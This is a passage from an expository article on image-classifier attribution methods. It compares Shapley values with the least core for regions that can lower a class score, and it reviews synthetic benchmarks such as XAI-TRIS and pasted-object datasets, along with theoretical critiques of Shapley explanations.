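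Nagarajan and colleagues partly agree with this. In their discussion, they call the least core a "complementary attribution method" and quote a 1988 essay by the game theorists Hart and Mas-Colell, who recommend studying several solution concepts because "they illuminate the problem from different angles". Elsewhere in the paper, they interpret the marker results as support for their prediction that the Shapley value can over-credit a distractor. Kera and colleagues go further, writing that the Shapley value "failed" in those experiments. The experiments better support "complementary", because they show how the two rules differ but provide no third measure of what the credit should have been.

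### Tests with planted evidence

Benchmarks with planted evidence offer a standard that depends on neither rule. Researchers generate the pictures, so they know which pixels carry information about the label, and check whether a heatmap highlights those pixels.

*XAI-TRIS* uses 40,000 pictures of 64 by 64 pixels for each test scenario. Each picture contains one or two figures made of four squares, in the shape of a T or an L, on a noisy background. In the simplest task, a T near the top left means one class and an L near the bottom right means the other. In harder versions, the figures move and rotate, or they multiply the background instead of being added to it. In another, both figures are always present and the class depends on whether they have the same sign. The background is independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph from ImageNet. Smoothing creates suppressors because a pixel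 just outside a figure has noise similar to the noise inside it, so the classifier can use the outside pixel to correct the ones inside.

The study tested 16 attribution methods on three kinds of classifier. SHAP, a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values, was one of the four methods in the main comparison. The researchers also scored maps that ignore the classifier, such as random numbers and the output of edge detectors. Popular attribution methods often did not score significantly better than these maps, and they credited pixels that had no statistical relationship to the class.

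This is a serious problem for heatmaps, but it differs from the one that contextual distractors raise. One of the three classifiers is linear. When masking uses a fixed fill, a pixel changes a linear classifier's logit by the same amount in every context. That amount is the pixel's full-image effect, its Shapley value and its least-core credit. If a suppressor pixel has non-zero credit in such a model, averaging did not cause it, and switching to the least core would not change it.

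A nonlinear example leads to the same conclusion. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, combine two signals, s₁ and s₂, with a disturbance d:

$$x_1=s_1+d,\qquad x_2=s_2-d,\qquad x_3=d$$

The label is the sign of s₁s₂. The third input carries no information about the label, but the best classifier needs it to remove the disturbance. The classifier's score is

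$$f(x)=(x_1-x_3)(x_2+x_3)$$

In a simulation with 2,500 data points and a smoothed version of this classifier, Gjølbye and colleagues found that KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, gave the suppressor x₃ substantial importance, as did LIME and the gradient.

They do not check whether the suppressor is a contextual distractor, but checking is easy for the unsmoothed score. If a missing input counts as 0, the full-input effect of x₃ is d(s₁ − s₂) + d², and its Shapley value is d(s₁ − s₂)/2. The table shows two cases with d = 1.

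| s₁, s₂ | Score | Score without x₃ | Effect of x₃ | Shapley value of x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1 | 3 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 4 | −1 | −1 |

In the first row, the positive credit is a false positive by the standard of statistical association, but x₃ does raise the score. In the second row, x₃ corresponds to a contextual distractor and correctly gets negative credit. The formulas show that whenever the effect is negative, d(s₁ − s₂) is also negative, and so is the Shapley value. The suppressor in this example can therefore never be a contextual distractor with positive credit.

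Gjølbye and colleagues propose a correction called PatternLocal. It starts from a local linear approximation of the classifier, such as the one KernelSHAP produces. Then, using training examples near the picture being explained, it credits each feature according to how strongly the feature varies with the approximation's output. In their tests on the *XAI-TRIS* pictures, PatternLocal consistently outperformed the other methods. In the example above, it removed nearly all of the suppressor's credit. Their calculation gives exactly zero, but it uses the covariances of the whole dataset. Giving nearby examples more weight, as PatternLocal does, changes those covariances and generally leaves some credit on x₃.

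Such a correction might not help with contextual distractors, because it is meant to remove credit from features unrelated to the label. The red marker is related to the label, and flames on stoves and flags on flagpoles most likely are too. If association with the label is the standard, all of these regions are legitimate evidence. The scores in these benchmarks aren't designed to measure whether their credit should be positive or negative for a given class and picture.

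One score in *XAI-TRIS* ranks pixels by the absolute size of their credit. Another measures the share of the total credit that falls on the planted pixels. If we apply this second score to the absolute credits in the six-player game, treating the useful players as the planted evidence, the Shapley value scores 44/50, or 88 per cent. The nucleolus scores only 70/90, or 78 per cent, because it gives the harmful pair a large negative credit of −20.

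### Benchmarks that paste in objects

*Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (2019), by Yang and Kim, comes closer to the marker experiment. The researchers cut objects such as dogs and backpacks out of photographs and pasted them into scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, making 1,000 pictures for each combination of 10 kinds of object and 10 kinds of scene. Each picture has an object label and a scene label, and a classifier can learn to predict either. Since every object appears equally often in every scene, the object doesn't help predict the scene. An attribution method should therefore give the dog less credit in a scene classifier than in an object classifier.

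A pasted dog could easily be a contextual distractor for "bedroom". It is a third to half the size of the scene, so it hides part of the bedroom and may lower the logit even if the classifier has learned nothing about dogs.

The researchers also built datasets in which an object appears in every picture of some scene classes. One could use these to test over-credit with known evidence and without masking. For example, if dogs appear in all the bamboo forests and nowhere else, a dog is evidence against "bedroom". One could paste a dog into a new bedroom picture and subtract the original picture's "bedroom" logit from the new one to get the dog's true effect. Because the dog also hides furniture, which could itself lower the logit, one could repeat the test with a second classifier trained on dogs in all ten scenes. If the dog lowered the logit clearly more in the first classifier than in the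 second, the first classifier's heatmap would deserve criticism for giving the dog positive credit for "bedroom".

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, also modify a dataset so that the correct attribution is known. They report several deficiencies in saliency maps, rationales and attention weights, and recommend testing new attribution methods this way before relying on them. They also point out that researchers have no agreed definition of "attribution", which has led to many competing methods. The lack of an agreed definition supports part of the defence of Shapley values, because a method can be wrong only relative to some definition.

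*AttributionLab* (2023) tests methods in a fully synthetic setting and acknowledges that this may look primitive compared with real datasets and the networks trained on them. With planted evidence, the more researchers control a picture, the less it resembles the photographs in which people might encounter a distractor.

Adhikari and colleagues used more realistic pictures, but their results don't cover Shapley values. They left out SHAP and LIME because they consider them unable to produce smooth heatmaps for images. For five other methods, they measured the share of attribution that falls inside the object's outline. In correctly labelled pictures, most of the attribution fell on the object, but backgrounds without any information also received a noticeable share. Attribution outside an object is therefore not enough to show that the classifier found anything useful there.

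### General results on Shapley explanations

Several theoretical papers criticise Shapley explanations without mentioning distractors. The most relevant here is Li and colleagues' work on the linearity axiom. A linear rule gives every player zero credit in many games that are far from trivial, and adding any of these games to another game doesn't change the other game's credits.

One such game has a value of 1 when exactly one of two patches is visible, and 0 otherwise. Adding the first of the two raises the value by 1 and adding the second lowers it by 1, so each patch's Shapley value, which averages over all orders, is zero. The next table starts from the three-patch example and subtracts three times this game, with the animal and the background as the two patches.

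| Visible patches | Original logit | Modified logit |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| animal | 8 | 5 |
| background | 5 | 2 |
| corner | 0 | 0 |
| animal, background | 9 | 9 |
| animal, corner | 10 | 7 |
| background, corner | 5 | 2 |
| all three | 8 | 8 |

The Shapley values are 6, 2 and 0 in both games. In the original game, the background lowers the complete picture's logit by 2. In the modified game, it raises the logit in every context, including by 1 in the complete picture. Two pictures can therefore have identical heatmaps even though only one has a distractor in its background.

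The least core hardly separates the two cases either, giving the background 1.5 in the original game and about 1.67 in the modified one. Dropping linearity allows a rule to respond to the difference, but doesn't ensure a strong response.

Li and colleagues use games that give every player zero credit to prove that Shapley values can't reliably find the best order in which to add players. They measure an order by its inclusion AUC, the sum of the scores after each player is added. For any game with at least three players, the possible orders fall into two or more groups, and changing the game can move the best order into any of these groups without changing any Shapley value. They also found two four-player games in which the Shapley ranking gives the best order for each game but the worst order for their sum.

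An attribution can rank players well and still give them the wrong credit, though. In the six-player game, the Shapley ranking adds the four useful players from largest to smallest and then the harmful pair. The scores are 14, 26, 34, 100, 45 and 50, which add up to 269. No other order has a higher total, even though the Shapley value gives both members of the harmful pair positive credit. The minimum-norm least core gives the pair negative credit but ties the useful players, so its total can range from 241 to 269 depending on how the ties are broken.

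In the three-patch example, by contrast, the Shapley ranking puts the background second, for a total of 8 + 9 + 8 = 25, while the minimum-norm least core puts the corner second and reaches the maximum of 26. So over-credit can lead to a poor order, but it doesn't have to.

Li and colleagues included new methods of their own in their comparison on 12 tabular datasets. Like semivalues and the least core, these methods approximate the game by a sum of credits. But they raise each error to a power p before summing the errors, and they don't require the credits to add up to a fixed total. A power of 2 gives the Banzhaf value, and larger powers put more emphasis on the largest errors.

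| Method | Datasets on which it had the highest inclusion AUC |
|---|---|
| new methods, p = 2.5, 5 or 10 | 8 |
| minimum-norm least core | 2 |
| best of ten Beta-Shapley weightings | 2 |
| Banzhaf value | 0 |

The Shapley value is one of the ten Beta-Shapley weightings. The least core beat the best of these on six datasets, so it beat the Shapley value on at least six. But the new method with p = 5 beat the least core on ten of the 12 datasets. In this test, a compromise between the average error and the worst error usually worked better than concentrating on the worst error. This is some support for moving away from averages, but little for treating the least core as the correct answer.

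Li and colleagues connect their theorem to earlier criticism. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar and others (2020) question whether explanations need linearity, which is a doubt about the axioms rather than a claim about harmful regions. *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau and others, 2024) shows that Shapley values can fail to distinguish functions that behave differently near the input being explained. This supports the concern about distractors more directly, since the complete image and the same image without one region are also closely related inputs. In the modified game above, Shapley values fail to reflect the difference between them.

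Nagarajan and colleagues cite *On the failings of Shapley values for explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), among other critiques, when they discuss misleading importance scores. They describe contextual distractors as a specific mechanism behind such failures. The general criticism makes misleading credit less surprising, but it can't show how often contextual distractors cause it in photographs.

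In *Rethinking Shapley value for negative interactions in non-convex games*, Chang, Lee and Choi (2025) study negative interactions, in which two players together add less than the sum of what each adds alone. In the three-patch example, the animal is worth 8 and the background 5, but together they are worth only 9. Every region that helps in weak contexts and does harm in strong ones has negative interactions with the rest of the picture. Redundant patches of fur also have them but do no harm, so a negative interaction alone doesn't identify a distractor. Nagarajan and colleagues group this paper with methods that modify the Shapley value to account for interactions but still average over contexts. If such a method gave distractors suitable credit, the problem would be how the Shapley value averages, and one could correct it without adopting the least core.
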